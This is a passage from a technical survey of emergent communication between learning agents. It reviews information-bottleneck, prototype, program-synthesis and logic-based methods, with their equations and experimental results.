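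Lin and colleagues tried three games. In the first, two agents each see a photograph and must name which of ten categories their partner's photograph belongs to. In the second, two agents on a 10 × 10 grid, each seeing only 3 × 3 cells, have to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the game with no reward. In the third, three agents look for a goal on a 15 × 15 grid. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

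| Speaker's training | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward, with the added terms of Eccles and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction (aeComm) | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Agents whose messages were trained on reward did barely better than agents without messages, and in the goal game they were slower on average. When Lin and colleagues also trained aeComm's speaker on reward, results got worse in two games and stayed about the same in the third. They suspect that this brings back the joint exploration problem. A speaker that reports what it sees gives the listener a steady signal to learn from. The agents don't need to share a code, because the listener can learn what each partner's symbols mean.

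In the door game, one cluster of messages corresponded to the red door being open, which is what the other agent needs to know. This was partly luck, because reconstruction favours whatever accounts for most of the 128 numbers, which may not be what the listener needs. Reward has some influence on those numbers, because the policy uses the same image encoder. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents describe everything indiscriminately and may fail where they have to be selective. In the example with the wall, aeComm would use a symbol for each western corner.

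### Snapping to the nearest prototype

Tucker and colleagues' *vector-quantised variational information bottleneck* (VQ-VIB) does charge for detail. The speaker has a codebook $\mathcal{C}$ of $K$ *prototypes*, vectors that training moves about. It turns its input into the centre and spread of a cloud of points, draws one point $z$ at random from the cloud, and sends the nearest prototype:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)), \qquad m = \arg\min_{\zeta \in \mathcal{C}} \|z - \zeta\|^2$$

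The message is discrete because the agent chooses from only $K$ prototypes. These prototypes have positions, so similar meanings can have neighbouring symbols, whereas any two symbols in a one-hot vocabulary are equally far apart.

The agents maximise

$$\lambda_U U - \lambda_I \|x - \hat x\|^2 - \lambda_C D_{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \|\text{sg}[z] - m\|^2 - \alpha \|z - \text{sg}[m]\|^2$$

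averaged over situations, minus a small term that breaks ties between equally good solutions. The reconstruction error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ stands in for the divergence between beliefs. The next term, where $q(z|x)$ is the cloud for input $x$, is an upper limit on complexity. In one dimension it equals

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

which is zero when the cloud has centre 0 and spread 1. If every input produces that cloud, the message carries no information and costs nothing. Moving the centre to 2 costs 2 natural units, or about 2.9 bits, so it pays only if the distinction earns that much back.

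In the last two terms, "sg" marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first pulls the chosen prototype towards $z$, and the second pulls $z$ towards the prototype a quarter as strongly ($\alpha = 0.25$). The straight-through estimator bypasses the choice of prototype by passing the decoder's gradient directly to $z$.

Tucker and colleagues first used VQ-VIB for navigation. A speaker sees a target and sends one message at the start to a listener, which has to reach the target without seeing it. Both lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from the target. No gradients pass between the agents. As the penalty weight $\lambda_C$ rose, the speaker used fewer symbols and the listener stopped at fewer places, although the codebook stayed the same size. Neighbouring regions had neighbouring prototypes. For a given number of bits, agents using VQ-VIB got more reward than those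 using one-hot symbols or an earlier prototype method. With 100 prototypes instead of 9, they got almost as much reward as agents using real-valued vectors. Raising the weight on informativeness also made agents learn faster and get more reward, which fits with the success of aeComm.

Tucker and colleagues then compared the agents' codes with human languages, using a game in which a speaker sees one of 330 colours and a listener has to pick it out from a pair. The World Color Survey records how speakers of 110 languages name the same colours, so the researchers could look for the agents' code nearest to each language as the penalty changed. On a scale where 0 means identical naming, the average distance between a language and the nearest code was 0.16. For agents trained on reward alone, it was 0.42.

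One-hot symbols also scored 0.16, so the human-like colour categories came from the training objective, not the prototypes. The prototypes did let VQ-VIB earn more reward than one-hot symbols for the same number of bits. A workshop version, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), also reported that the distance between two VQ-VIB messages accounted for 97% of the variation in the distance between their colours, against 76% for one-hot symbols. The comparison with languages is generous because it matches each language with the closest code. It also covers only colour, where human naming was already known to be close to the best possible trade-off between bits and informativeness.

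Later work has tried to give such codes more structure. *CtD* (2026) notes that Tucker and colleagues never measured whether their codes were compositional, and that naming a single colour doesn't require compositionality. VQ-VIB can send several prototypes by splitting its vector into segments and matching each segment to a prototype. *CtD* instead sends the prototypes most similar to the whole vector, and drops the random sampling.

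### What networks do without a price on bits

Agents compress their messages to some extent even when nothing requires them to. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an eight-bit number and showed the receiver the last $k$ bits. The receiver had to identify the whole number. The sender could use 1,024 symbols, more than enough to send all eight bits.

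The least it can send follows from a chain of inequalities. If $R$ is what the receiver sees, then

$$H(X) \ge H(M) \ge H(M \mid R) \ge H(\text{answer} \mid R) = 8 - k$$

A sender that follows a fixed rule can't add uncertainty to what it sees, and a receiver that follows a fixed rule can't get more information from a message than it contains. The final equality holds when the answers are right.

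The messages of successful pairs stayed close to this minimum for every $k$ below 8. The same happened when agents sorted pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The effect persisted even in the two of three training methods that included a term encouraging more varied messages. It was stronger when the Gumbel-softmax temperature was low. Codes that began with too much or too little entropy moved closer to the minimum. Kharitonov and colleagues think part of the reason is that a more complex code is harder for two agents to coordinate on.

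The one exception was when the receiver could see all eight bits. The messages still carried information, but shuffling them did not change the receiver's answers. So the sender is under pressure to compress its messages only when the receiver uses them.

These results cover only successful runs, and with one of the methods only about one in five runs succeeded. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) was less favourable. It found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and accuracy, but also many codes far from the best combinations of high accuracy and low entropy. The paper leaves open whether minimisation is a general rule.

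Networks also use longer messages than they need. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had a speaker name 1,000 inputs. The most common input appeared 13% of the time, and the rarest appeared a thousand times less often. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, but with an alphabet of 40 symbols, an ideal code would never need more than three, counting the marker that ends a message. The networks tended to use long messages and gave the most frequent inputs the longest ones.

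The preference for long messages seems to come from the listener. Untrained speakers showed no preference for length, whereas untrained listeners responded more distinctly to long messages. The speaker faced no penalty for length, so nothing pushed it towards shorter messages. People behave similarly in experiments where longer messages take no extra effort. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised length, the codes began to follow Zipf's law, and *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes the same change after researchers added human-like biases towards efficiency.

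The two findings are compatible because entropy measures the distinctions a code makes, regardless of how many symbols it uses to make them. Sending "2222222222" for the north-east carries no more information than sending "2". A discrete channel may therefore lead agents to a small set of meanings without any added incentive, but a designer who wants short messages usually has to add one.

### Symbols without a common reward

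Compression can also come from finding a single description that accounts for two agents' separate views. The *Metropolis–Hastings captioning game* treats a caption as a *latent variable*, an unseen cause of what both agents observe. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) uses this game to test whether agents with different vision can agree on symbols without sharing a reward or exchanging gradients.

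Two agents look at differently cropped versions of the same photograph. The speaker proposes a caption $m^*$ of up to five tokens from a vocabulary of 100, which mean nothing at first. The listener produces its own caption $m$ and accepts the speaker's with probability

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(h \mid m^*)}{p(h \mid m)}\right)$$

where $h$ is what the listener sees, as encoded by its own vision network. If the speaker's caption makes the listener's view half as likely as its own caption does, it accepts half of the time. It then trains on whichever caption won, and the two swap roles.

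The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution that is too hard to calculate. The probability of a caption given both views is proportional to its probability given the speaker's view, times the probability of the listener's view given the caption. The speaker's proposals already reflect the first factor, so the listener only has to check the second. Ochiai and colleagues note that this approximation is least accurate at the start, before the agents' captions mean anything.

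When the agents had identical vision networks, one agent's caption identified the right photograph out of ten for the other agent 75.5% of the time. The rate fell to 62.0% when one agent had a smaller network from the same family, and to 35.5% when the two networks had learned to process images in quite different ways. In that last case, the agents also shared fewer captions, and each caption covered a more mixed set of images.

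The listener's check was essential. When the listener accepted every proposal, the middle pair still agreed fairly well, but they used only about 4 different captions instead of 91, and the rate fell to 15.8%. When it accepted proposals at random, as often as under the proper rule, the rate was 10%, which is chance. Agents can agree by saying the same thing about everything, much like the useless equilibrium in Lewis's game. Having each agent test captions against its own view prevents this.

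The experiment is good evidence that agents can develop shared symbols without a shared goal, although it included only three training runs per setting. Because these agents take no actions and earn no reward, it does not show whether the symbols would help a team catch anything.

### Messages over a lossy channel

Agents trained to communicate may later have to compress their messages to fit a real channel. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) study this case in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, using a method called MARC. MARC's messages are vectors of ten real numbers rather than symbols.

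MARC trains messages to help predict what an agent will observe next. A network $g$ receives past observations and messages, and training adds its error to the usual reward-based loss:

$$L_m = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|o_{t+1} - g(o_{\le t}, m_{\le t})\big\|^2$$

Pina and colleagues justify this by proving that knowing past messages can't increase uncertainty about the next observation. That is true of any message, including random noise, so the evidence for MARC has to come from the experiments.

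In a hunt with four predators and two prey on a 7 × 7 grid, the team lost points when a predator attacked alone. MARC and CommNet succeeded under the two heavier penalties, while the other two communication methods and agents without messages failed. MARC also did well in several battles from the video game *StarCraft*, including one in which only a scout knew where the enemy was.

To imitate a narrow channel, Pina and colleagues then compressed the messages with the *discrete cosine transform*, which turns the message's $C$ numbers, $m_1$ to $m_C$, into weights on $C$ waves. The weight on wave $k$, counting from 0, is

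$$F_k = 2\sum_{j=1}^{C} m_j \cos\Big(\frac{\pi k}{C}\big(j - \tfrac12\big)\Big)$$

The sender transmits only some of these weights, and the receiver rebuilds an approximate message from them. Performance dropped as compression increased, but the agents could still learn. In one *StarCraft* battle, they continued to perform much better than agents that exchanged no messages.

The evidence that MARC's messages are clearer is weaker. In one episode with the prediction term, their values lay between about −4 and 4, compared with about −10 and 10 without it. Their entropy was about 1.3 with the term and 2.1 without it. But the entropy of real-valued messages depends on their scale, so dividing every value by 2.5 would lower it by at least as much without changing what a listener could learn.

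The bottleneck can also target the receiver's future instead of the sender's. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025), the message must help predict what the receiver will see next, given the information the receiver already has. This target is closer to what a teammate needs, because it gives no credit for repeating that information.

### Short codes and readable codes

*Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), which presents a successor to VQ-VIB, provides the best test of whether compression produces the abstractions that people use. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents on ordinary photographs, with different weights on utility, informativeness and complexity. The speaker had to tell the listener which of two objects in a photograph it meant, such as a batter and another baseball player. The researchers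 then measured the distance between the agents' words and the names that English speakers had given to the same objects, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 would mean that the agents grouped objects exactly as English does.

| Training weights | Task success | Distance from English | Difference in vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.95 | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness only | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1,687 |
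| Low complexity only | 0.58 | 0.99 | 381 |
| Closest match (0.5% utility, 98% informativeness, 1.5% complexity) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 22 |

Agents trained only to compress their messages used one word for everything. With a very small weight on compression and a large weight on informativeness, they developed a vocabulary about the size of the English one. Its distance from English was still 0.55, only slightly smaller than with no compression. The agents had extra words for unusual-looking members of a category, and the distance for typical objects was 0.45.

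These figures are favourable because Gualdoni and colleagues chose that mix of weights for its match with English. The agents' vision also came from a network trained on images that people had labelled, though Gualdoni and colleagues consider its influence negligible. Task success was 0.72 with this mix, compared with 0.95 for agents trained on utility alone. In this setting, the codes with the highest task success were among the least like English.

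A code can also be too small to translate well. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (Tucker et al., 2022) paired simulated English speakers with listeners trained by VQ-VIB. The pairs did better as the listeners' code became more complex, but only until it was as complex as English.

The bottleneck objective doesn't refer to a human reader, so the choice of symbols is as arbitrary as in Lewis's game. Even with a key to the merged code for the four corners, someone who didn't know about the wall would have no reason to expect one word to stand for two corners.

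## Building messages from programs and logic

Supporters of programs and logic want the designer to supply categories that people already use. People can then read a message made of statements such as `prey_at(7,6)` without a key. The designer can build this structure into the choice of whom to contact, the vocabulary, or the reasoning behind a message, but making one of these readable doesn't guarantee that the others are. For example, an agent may follow a readable rule about which teammate to ask and then receive a vector that nobody can read.

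### Choosing whom to ask

If each of 20 agents asks all the others for a message, the team sends 380 messages at every step. Limiting agents to their nearest neighbours would reduce this number, but an agent may most need to hear from a more distant agent in its path. In *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021) instead search for a short program that selects which agents to ask.

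In their main tasks, agents cross a flat space to reach their goals without colliding. Each agent sees roughly where the others are, but not their goals or planned routes. At every step it requests messages from $K$ others and then chooses its velocity. The agents should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \max_i \deg(i; c_t)\Big]$$

Here $c_t$ records who asks whom at step $t$, and $\deg(i; c_t)$ counts the messages that agent $i$ sends and receives. The penalty therefore depends on the busiest agent. Because the penalty is a count, it has no useful gradient, so Inala and colleagues split the problem into four steps.

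They first ignore the penalty and train a *transformer*, a network that learns how much weight to put on each of its inputs. Every agent hears from every other. Agent $i$ computes a query $q^i$ from its own state and a key $k^{i,j}$ for each agent $j$ it sees. The weight it puts on $j$'s message is

$$\alpha^{j \to i} = \frac{\exp(\langle q^i, k^{i,j}\rangle / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(\langle q^i, k^{i,l}\rangle / \sqrt{d})}$$

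where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, and a large one suggests a useful contact. But none is exactly zero, so each agent still needs all the messages. The method trains this network by passing gradients through the simulator, which requires known and differentiable physics.

The second step is to define a small language of rules. An agent lists the others and applies one of two forms:

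$$R ::= \text{argmax}(\text{map}(F, \text{filter}(B, \ell))) \;\mid\; \text{random}(\text{filter}(B, \ell))$$

The filter $B$ keeps the agents on list $\ell$ that meet a condition. The agent then asks either the remaining agent with the highest score $F$ or a random one. A program consists of $K$ such rules, and all agents use the same program.

The third step searches for a good program using *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), the family of methods that includes the Metropolis–Hastings rule from the captioning game. The search makes small random changes to a program and tends to keep those that improve its score. It sometimes accepts a worse program, which helps it avoid getting stuck on one that no small change would improve. The score penalises programs for overloading the busiest agent and for making agents act differently from the original transformer. Each search takes 10,000 steps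 and uses 300 recorded episodes, so the agents don't have to act out every candidate program.

Finally, the program replaces the transformer's choice of contacts. Suppose an agent puts weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on four other agents, and the program selects the first two. Their weights become $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ and $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$, and the rest become zero. The transformer is then retrained to work with the remaining messages.

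Inala and colleagues give an example in which two groups of agents swap sides. The search produced this program:

$$\text{argmax}(\text{map}(-d^{i,j}, \text{filter}(\theta^{i,j} \ge -1.85, \ell))), \qquad \text{random}(\text{filter}(d^{i,j} \ge 3.41, \ell))$$

Here $d^{i,j}$ is the distance between two agents and $\theta^{i,j}$ is the angle between them in radians. Under this rule, an agent first asks the nearest agent whose angle is at least −1.85, then asks a random agent at least 3.41 units away. The angle condition excludes about a fifth of all directions. The nearest agent belongs to the same group, and a collision with it is likely. The distant agent belongs to the other group, whose route matters for planning.

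The random choice spreads the work. If ten agents in similar positions follow the same fixed rule, they may all ask the same agent, which then has to send ten messages. If each picks at random from ten agents, the busiest one almost always gets four requests or fewer.

Inala and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. In one, up to four groups crossed the same space. In another, three groups moved between neighbouring areas of a 3 × 3 grid. In both, agents using the program did about as well as agents that received messages from every other agent, and the busiest agent handled fewer messages than with any other method. This required retraining, because keeping only the messages with the largest weights limited how many each agent received but left a few agents sending messages to many others.

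The result was weaker in the third task, where agents had to divide a set of goals among themselves. Agents using the program did slightly worse than those that heard from everyone and about as well as those that asked their nearest neighbours, though the busiest agent had fewer messages to handle. All three groups did much better than agents without messages. A readable rule can reduce the number of messages without necessarily choosing better contacts than a rule based on distance.

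The messages are still vectors that a neural network produces. A reader of the program can tell that an agent will ask a distant teammate, but not what the teammate will send. Inala and colleagues leave the task of understanding the messages to future work.

### Naming common procedures

A designer can also start with a few meaningful instructions and let agents coin names for combinations of them, much as people do in conversation. In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) split 98 people into pairs, each with an architect and a builder. The architect saw a picture of two block towers and typed instructions of up to 100 characters at a time. The builder couldn't see the picture or reply, but the architect could watch the builder place the blocks. There were only three different towers, each made of two horizontal and two vertical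 blocks, and each of the three possible pairs of towers came up four times in 12 rounds.

Builders were accurate from the start, misplacing about one block, and improved with practice. Architects used about 11 fewer words each time the same towers reappeared. "Block" and "horizontal" became less common, while "shape" and "C" became more common, because architects had begun to name whole towers. The words used by different pairs also diverged, which fits Lewis's view of meaning as convention.

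McCarthy and colleagues explain this with *library learning*, a method that looks for sequences worth naming. A library $\mathcal{L}$ starts with basic commands such as "place a horizontal block" and "move left". After seeing scenes $T_1$ to $T_N$, the learner scores a new term $f$ by

$$P(\mathcal{L} \cup \{f\} \mid T_1, \dots, T_N) \propto e^{-w\, \text{size}(\mathcal{L} \cup \{f\})} \prod_{n=1}^{N} e^{-\text{MDL}(T_n \mid \mathcal{L} \cup \{f\})}$$

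The *minimum description length* (MDL) of a scene is the length of the shortest program that builds it using the library. The constant $w$ sets the penalty for a larger library. Taking logarithms shows that a new term is worth adding when it shortens the programs seen so far by more than $w$ symbols in total.

Suppose a tower takes four symbols to describe. A one-symbol name saves three symbols each time the tower appears. If adding the name carries a penalty of $w = 1.5$, the savings exceed the penalty after one appearance. At $w = 3.2$ this takes two appearances, and at $w = 9.6$ it takes four. McCarthy and colleagues tried these three values in their simulations, and the highest one delayed learning.

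The simulated architect weighed the length of its instructions against the risk that the builder would misunderstand them. With no weight on length, it kept describing single blocks, and with too much, it used new names too early and caused more errors. A weight of 0.3 matched people best, but the model always named parts of towers before whole ones, which people rarely did. The model also gave both partners the same library automatically, so they only had to agree on which word went with which entry.

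Jergéus, Oinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning Abstractions via Reinforcement Learning*, turned this game into a reinforcement learning task. Their architect is a network that sees the goal and the current state of a 6 × 6 grid. At first it can send 12 messages, each telling the builder to place a vertical or horizontal block in one of six positions. Training alternates between three phases:

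- In the *wake phase*, the architect learns by trial and error, using Q-learning, which messages to send.
- In the *sleep phase*, a program searches its recent messages for common sequences, scores them by length and frequency, and turns the best one into a new message.
- In the *dream phase*, the architect relives stored experience with the new message in place of the old sequence. This gives the message a sensible Q-value before the next wake phase begins.

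The architect had to learn to build an upside-down U, a C and an L in 11 placements on the grid.

| Architect's vocabulary | Training needed to build every shape |
|---|---|
| Single-block messages only | Over 350,000 epochs |
| Single-block messages and invented ones | 160,000 epochs |
| Single-block messages and suitable shapes, given from the start | 17,500 epochs |

Having the right vocabulary greatly reduced the training needed, but inventing it helped much less than starting with it. The architect that invented its own terms needed less than half as much training as the one without them, but nine times as much as the one that started with them. It added only two terms, the upside-down U very early and the C towards the end. The training comparisons are only suggestive, because Jergéus and colleagues trained just one architect without the terms and one that started with them.

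The builder was designed to understand every message, including new ones, so the architect could coin terms without any risk of confusing it. In effect, the experiment shows how one agent benefits from gaining new actions, rather than how two agents come to share a language.

### Does the reward favour abstraction?

Jergéus and colleagues meant their reward to encourage short exchanges. At step $t$ it is

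$$R_t = \big(0.1 \times \text{matching squares} + \mathbb{1}[\text{goal complete}]\big) \times 0.9^t$$

The last factor reduces later rewards. "Matching squares" counts the goal squares that the most recently placed block newly covers. This definition is clear when a message places one block but ambiguous when it places several.

Take a shape made of three blocks, each covering two squares, and let the first message have $t = 0$.

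| How the architect builds the shape | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three messages | $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 1.2 \times 0.81$ | 1.35 |
| One message, if only the last block's squares count | $0.2 + 1$ | 1.20 |
| One message, if all six squares count | $0.6 + 1$ | 1.60 |

The architect earns more by using the abstraction if all the squares count, but more by spelling the shape out if only the last block counts, because it collects a small reward for every block. This advantage of spelling out grows with the size of the shape. For a four-block shape, the architect would earn 1.42 with four messages but still only 1.20 with one. Starting the count at $t = 1$ would multiply every total by 0.9 and leave the order unchanged. Q-learning often discounts future rewards as well, and in the three-block case an extra discount of more than about 7% per step would make the single message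 better under either reading.

The faster learning doesn't show which interpretation is right, because abstractions also make the search easier. An untrained architect that picks from 12 messages at random has one chance in $12^3 = 1{,}728$ of sending three particular messages in the right order. With a thirteenth message for the whole shape, it has one chance in 13 of sending that message. So the architect could learn faster with abstractions even if longer exchanges earned slightly more reward.

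### Making the builder learn each new word

*PACE* (Thomas, Silvi and colleagues, 2024) criticises both earlier models for giving the builder too much knowledge. The architect still composes programs from explicit instructions, but the builder has to learn what each instruction's signal means. The architect's network turns an instruction into one of 30 symbols. The builder's network takes the symbol and the current grid and predicts what the grid should look like next. The builder gets the positions of blocks separately, so the symbols only have to describe shapes.

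A new term gives the architect a choice between a short program that the builder may misunderstand and a long one that it knows. The architect scores a program $p$ by

$$Q(p) = \prod_{i=1}^{|p|} 0.99\, Q(a_i)$$

where $Q(a_i)$ is a running estimate of how often the builder carries out instruction $a_i$ correctly. Suppose the builder gets familiar instructions right 98% of the time. A program of ten familiar instructions then scores $(0.99 \times 0.98)^{10} \approx 0.74$. A program of four familiar instructions and one new term scores about $0.88\,Q(\text{new})$. The architect prefers the shorter program once the builder gets the new term right about 84% of the time. Until then, the builder learns the term from programs that the architect picks at random.

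Over 16 runs, the average program length fell from 9.95 instructions to 4.92. An architect that always used the shortest program shortened its messages even more, but the builder's accuracy dropped with each new term and eventually stopped recovering. Starting new terms with an estimate of 0 worked better than starting them at 1, because an estimate of 1 led the architect to use them before the builder was ready.

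The agents kept a term for two stacked vertical blocks but dropped one for a shape like an H on its side. The stacked blocks were more than 20 times as common, so the builder had more chances to learn the term. As the language grew, new terms became harder to learn, and eventually the agents stopped adopting them. Unlike McCarthy and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues didn't need to penalize larger libraries.

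This is better evidence about shared abstractions than the earlier experiment, because a new term is kept only if the builder can learn it. But reward only guides the choice between programs. Both networks learn the symbols from the correct next grid, with help from a speaker loss like that of Eccles and colleagues. In a hunt, nobody could supply B's correct next move for training.

### Descriptions that can be taken apart

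The architect's vocabulary is for giving instructions. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds messages that report what an agent sees, using entities, their attributes and the attributes' values. In the hunt, "prey, column, 7" and "prey, row, 6" would give the prey's position. The paper's system, Herm, packs these statements into a single vector that a person or program can unpack.

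It assigns a vector to each entity, attribute and value, then combines them with two operations. *Binding*, written $\otimes$, ties an attribute to its value. *Bundling* adds the results together:

$$m = \sum_{j} \text{id}_j \otimes \Big(\sum_{a} \text{attr}_a \otimes \text{val}_{j,a}\Big)$$

The sums run over the entities $j$ and attributes $a$ that the agent sees. A smaller version with vectors of four numbers shows why this works. Let binding multiply two vectors element by element, and choose

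- column = (1, 1, −1, −1) and row = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- seven = (1, 1, 1, −1) and six = (1, −1, 1, 1)

Binding column to seven gives (1, 1, −1, 1), and binding row to six gives (1, 1, 1, −1). Their sum is the message (2, 2, 0, 0). To find the column, the reader multiplies the message element by element with the column vector, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0) again. The dot product of this result with each possible value is 4 for seven and 0 for six, so the column is seven. Doing the same with the row vector gives 0 for seven and 4 for six.

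Herm uses a more complicated form of binding, *circular convolution*, and usually fewer than 256 numbers per message. Random vectors of that length are nearly at right angles to each other, so when a reader looks for one statement in the message, the others add only a little noise. If the vector is too short for the number of statements, they interfere with each other. Song and colleagues reduce this interference by grouping statements by entity. They also give similar values similar vectors. The vector for 70% health, for example, takes its first 70% from the vector for full health and the rest from the vector for zero health. A slightly distorted message is then more likely to decode to a nearby value than to a very different one.

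Herm reportedly outperformed other methods over noisy channels in several cooperative games. Training doesn't change how an agent writes its messages, so the agent always reports its whole view and its recent actions, whether or not anyone needs them. The receiver combines the message with its own and passes the result to a neural network, without first unpacking the message into statements. A person can therefore read the whole message and still not know which parts affected the receiver's choice.

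### Extracting rules from a network

We could learn more about an agent's behaviour from readable messages if its reasoning about them were also readable. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network whose layers can be turned into logical rules. DNF stands for *disjunctive normal form*, a way of writing any logical condition as a list of alternatives, each joining simple facts with "and" and "not".

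The inputs $x_i$ range from −1, for false, to 1, for true. Each node computes

$$\hat y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

where tanh squashes the result to between −1 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ the node acts like "and", and with $\delta = -1$ it acts like "or". Suppose a hunter should attack if it is next to the prey ($x_1$) and its partner is too ($x_2$), and both weights are 6. For "and", $\beta = 6 - 12 = -6$.

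| Next to the prey | Sum for "and" | Result | Sum for "or" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunters | $12 - 6 = 6$ | True | $12 + 6 = 18$ | True |
| One hunter | $0 - 6 = -6$ | False | $0 + 6 = 6$ | True |
| Neither | $-12 - 6 = -18$ | False | $-12 + 6 = -6$ | False |

In the version of the hunt where predators cannot see one another, $x_2$ would have to come from a message. One could then see the message's role in the decision from the rules that use it. This is only a possible application, since Baugh and colleagues tested the network on single agents.

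They train it with PPO, like an ordinary policy, and strengthen the logical behaviour gradually. Starting at full strength can prevent the network from learning any rules. Afterwards, a program removes connections that make no difference, changes the remaining weights to 6 or −6, and writes out the result as rules. One agent had to walk down a corridor in which moving left takes it right, and vice versa, at position 1. Its entire policy came out as

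`action(left) :- in_s_1.`
`action(right) :- not in_s_1.`

The symbol `:-` means "if". When the agent could see only the walls around it, position 1 looked the same as the next position, so the rules gave probabilities instead, with a 58% chance of going left when there was no wall on either side.

Translating a network into rules can change what it does. In blackjack, the translation lowered the win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. In another task, it failed because it rounded one node's weights on three conditions, 4.33, 1.29 and 0.76, all to 6. A condition that had hardly mattered could then trigger the action on its own, and the rules recommended two actions at once.

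When the translation works, a person can edit the policy as well as read it. In a corridor with doors, Baugh and colleagues changed the rules for what to do at the goal and converted them back into a network. The agent solved the new version in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while an ordinary network couldn't finish it.

### Tracking a team's progress

Some tasks depend on the order of events, which an agent may need to keep track of. A *reward machine* represents this order as a small set of states. Events move it from one state to another, and the designer attaches rewards to these moves. A reward machine for Lin and colleagues' game with the red and blue doors could look like this:

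| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors closed | Red door opens | Red door open | 0 |
| Both doors closed | Blue door opens | Failed | 0 |
| Red door open | Blue door opens | Finished | 1 |

In a team, each agent can carry its own copy of the reward machine. If A opens the red door where B can't see it, B's copy isn't updated and doesn't show that B can now open the blue door. A can correct it by sending one symbol for "red door open". The aeComm agents had to learn such a message, but a designer with a reward machine could have specified it in advance.

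The same reasoning suggests a minimal vocabulary. To keep the copies synchronized, a team needs symbols only for events that change the machine's state and that some agent might miss. The agents may still need other messages, because the machine records what must happen but not who should do it. For example, if both hunters know that the team has to reach two landmarks, they still have to decide who goes to which one.

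A reward machine can also be a poor guide to learning. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested reward machines with single agents. An agent using one earned no reward throughout training on grids where it had to find which of four keys matched a door. In a task that required touching coloured balls in two separate sequences, an agent using a reward machine did better than plain PPO. Murari and colleagues derived the machines from incomplete rules that agents had learned in easier tasks, so the failures may reflect those rules more than reward machines in general.

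Murari and colleagues also used the rules to adjust the probabilities of actions directly. At full strength, their method doubles the weight of every recommended action and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the rules recommend one action with probability 0.2, its probability rises to $0.4/1.2 \approx 0.33$. The effect fades during training, so the agent can eventually abandon bad advice. This was the only method that came close to the best possible performance on the largest grid with four keys.

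### Reasoning about causes

Logic can also shorten messages, because a receiver that can work something out doesn't need to be told. Thomas and Saad (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Reasoning Meets Signaling Game for Emergent Semantic Communications*, apply this idea to wireless networks. A speaker observes an event, identifies the things involved, and infers which of them caused which. The full description is

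$$\tilde z = (s_0, r_1, s_1, r_2, \dots, r_{N-1}, s_{N-1})$$

where each $s_i$ describes a thing and each $r_i$ describes a causal relation. The speaker leaves out the relations, because the listener can infer them from the things. With four things and ten numbers for each item, this cuts the description from 70 numbers to 40. The speaker then encodes what is left as a message from a finite vocabulary.

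The two agents learn the code in a version of Lewis's signalling game that includes context. *Alternating maximisation* finds the best rule for the speaker given a fixed rule for the listener, then does the reverse, and repeats. The resulting speaker divides the space of descriptions into regions and uses one message for each, much as VQ-VIB picks the nearest prototype. The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the description from the message and context.

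The listener then evaluates logical formulas of the form

$$l_1 \wedge l_2 \wedge \dots \wedge l_{D-1} \Rightarrow l_D$$

Each $l$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a network computes from the description. In the hunt, a formula might be "if the prey is in the north-east and it keeps still, then the north-east is the place to go". Uncertainty about each part carries over into the conclusion.

In simulations, Thomas and Saad found that their system needed fewer bits and conveyed meaning more reliably than systems without causal reasoning. However, their proof of convergence guarantees only a *local equilibrium*, which could be a poor code, as in Lewis's game. Leaving out the relations works only if the listener draws the same causal conclusions as the speaker. If A and B have different ideas about what makes prey run, B may understand the message but fill in the wrong cause.

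### Who supplies the predicates?

A *predicate* is a statement with slots to fill, such as `prey_at(column,row)`. Rules can only refer to what the available predicates describe, just as a program can only do what its basic instructions allow. In most of these systems, a person chose the predicates or instructions.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What training or search finds |
|---|---|---|
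| Neurosymbolic transformer | Features such as distance and angle, and the two forms of rule | The rules and the contents of messages |
| Architect and builder | Single-block instructions | Which sequences get a name |
| Herm | Entities, attributes and ranges of values | How the receiver uses messages |
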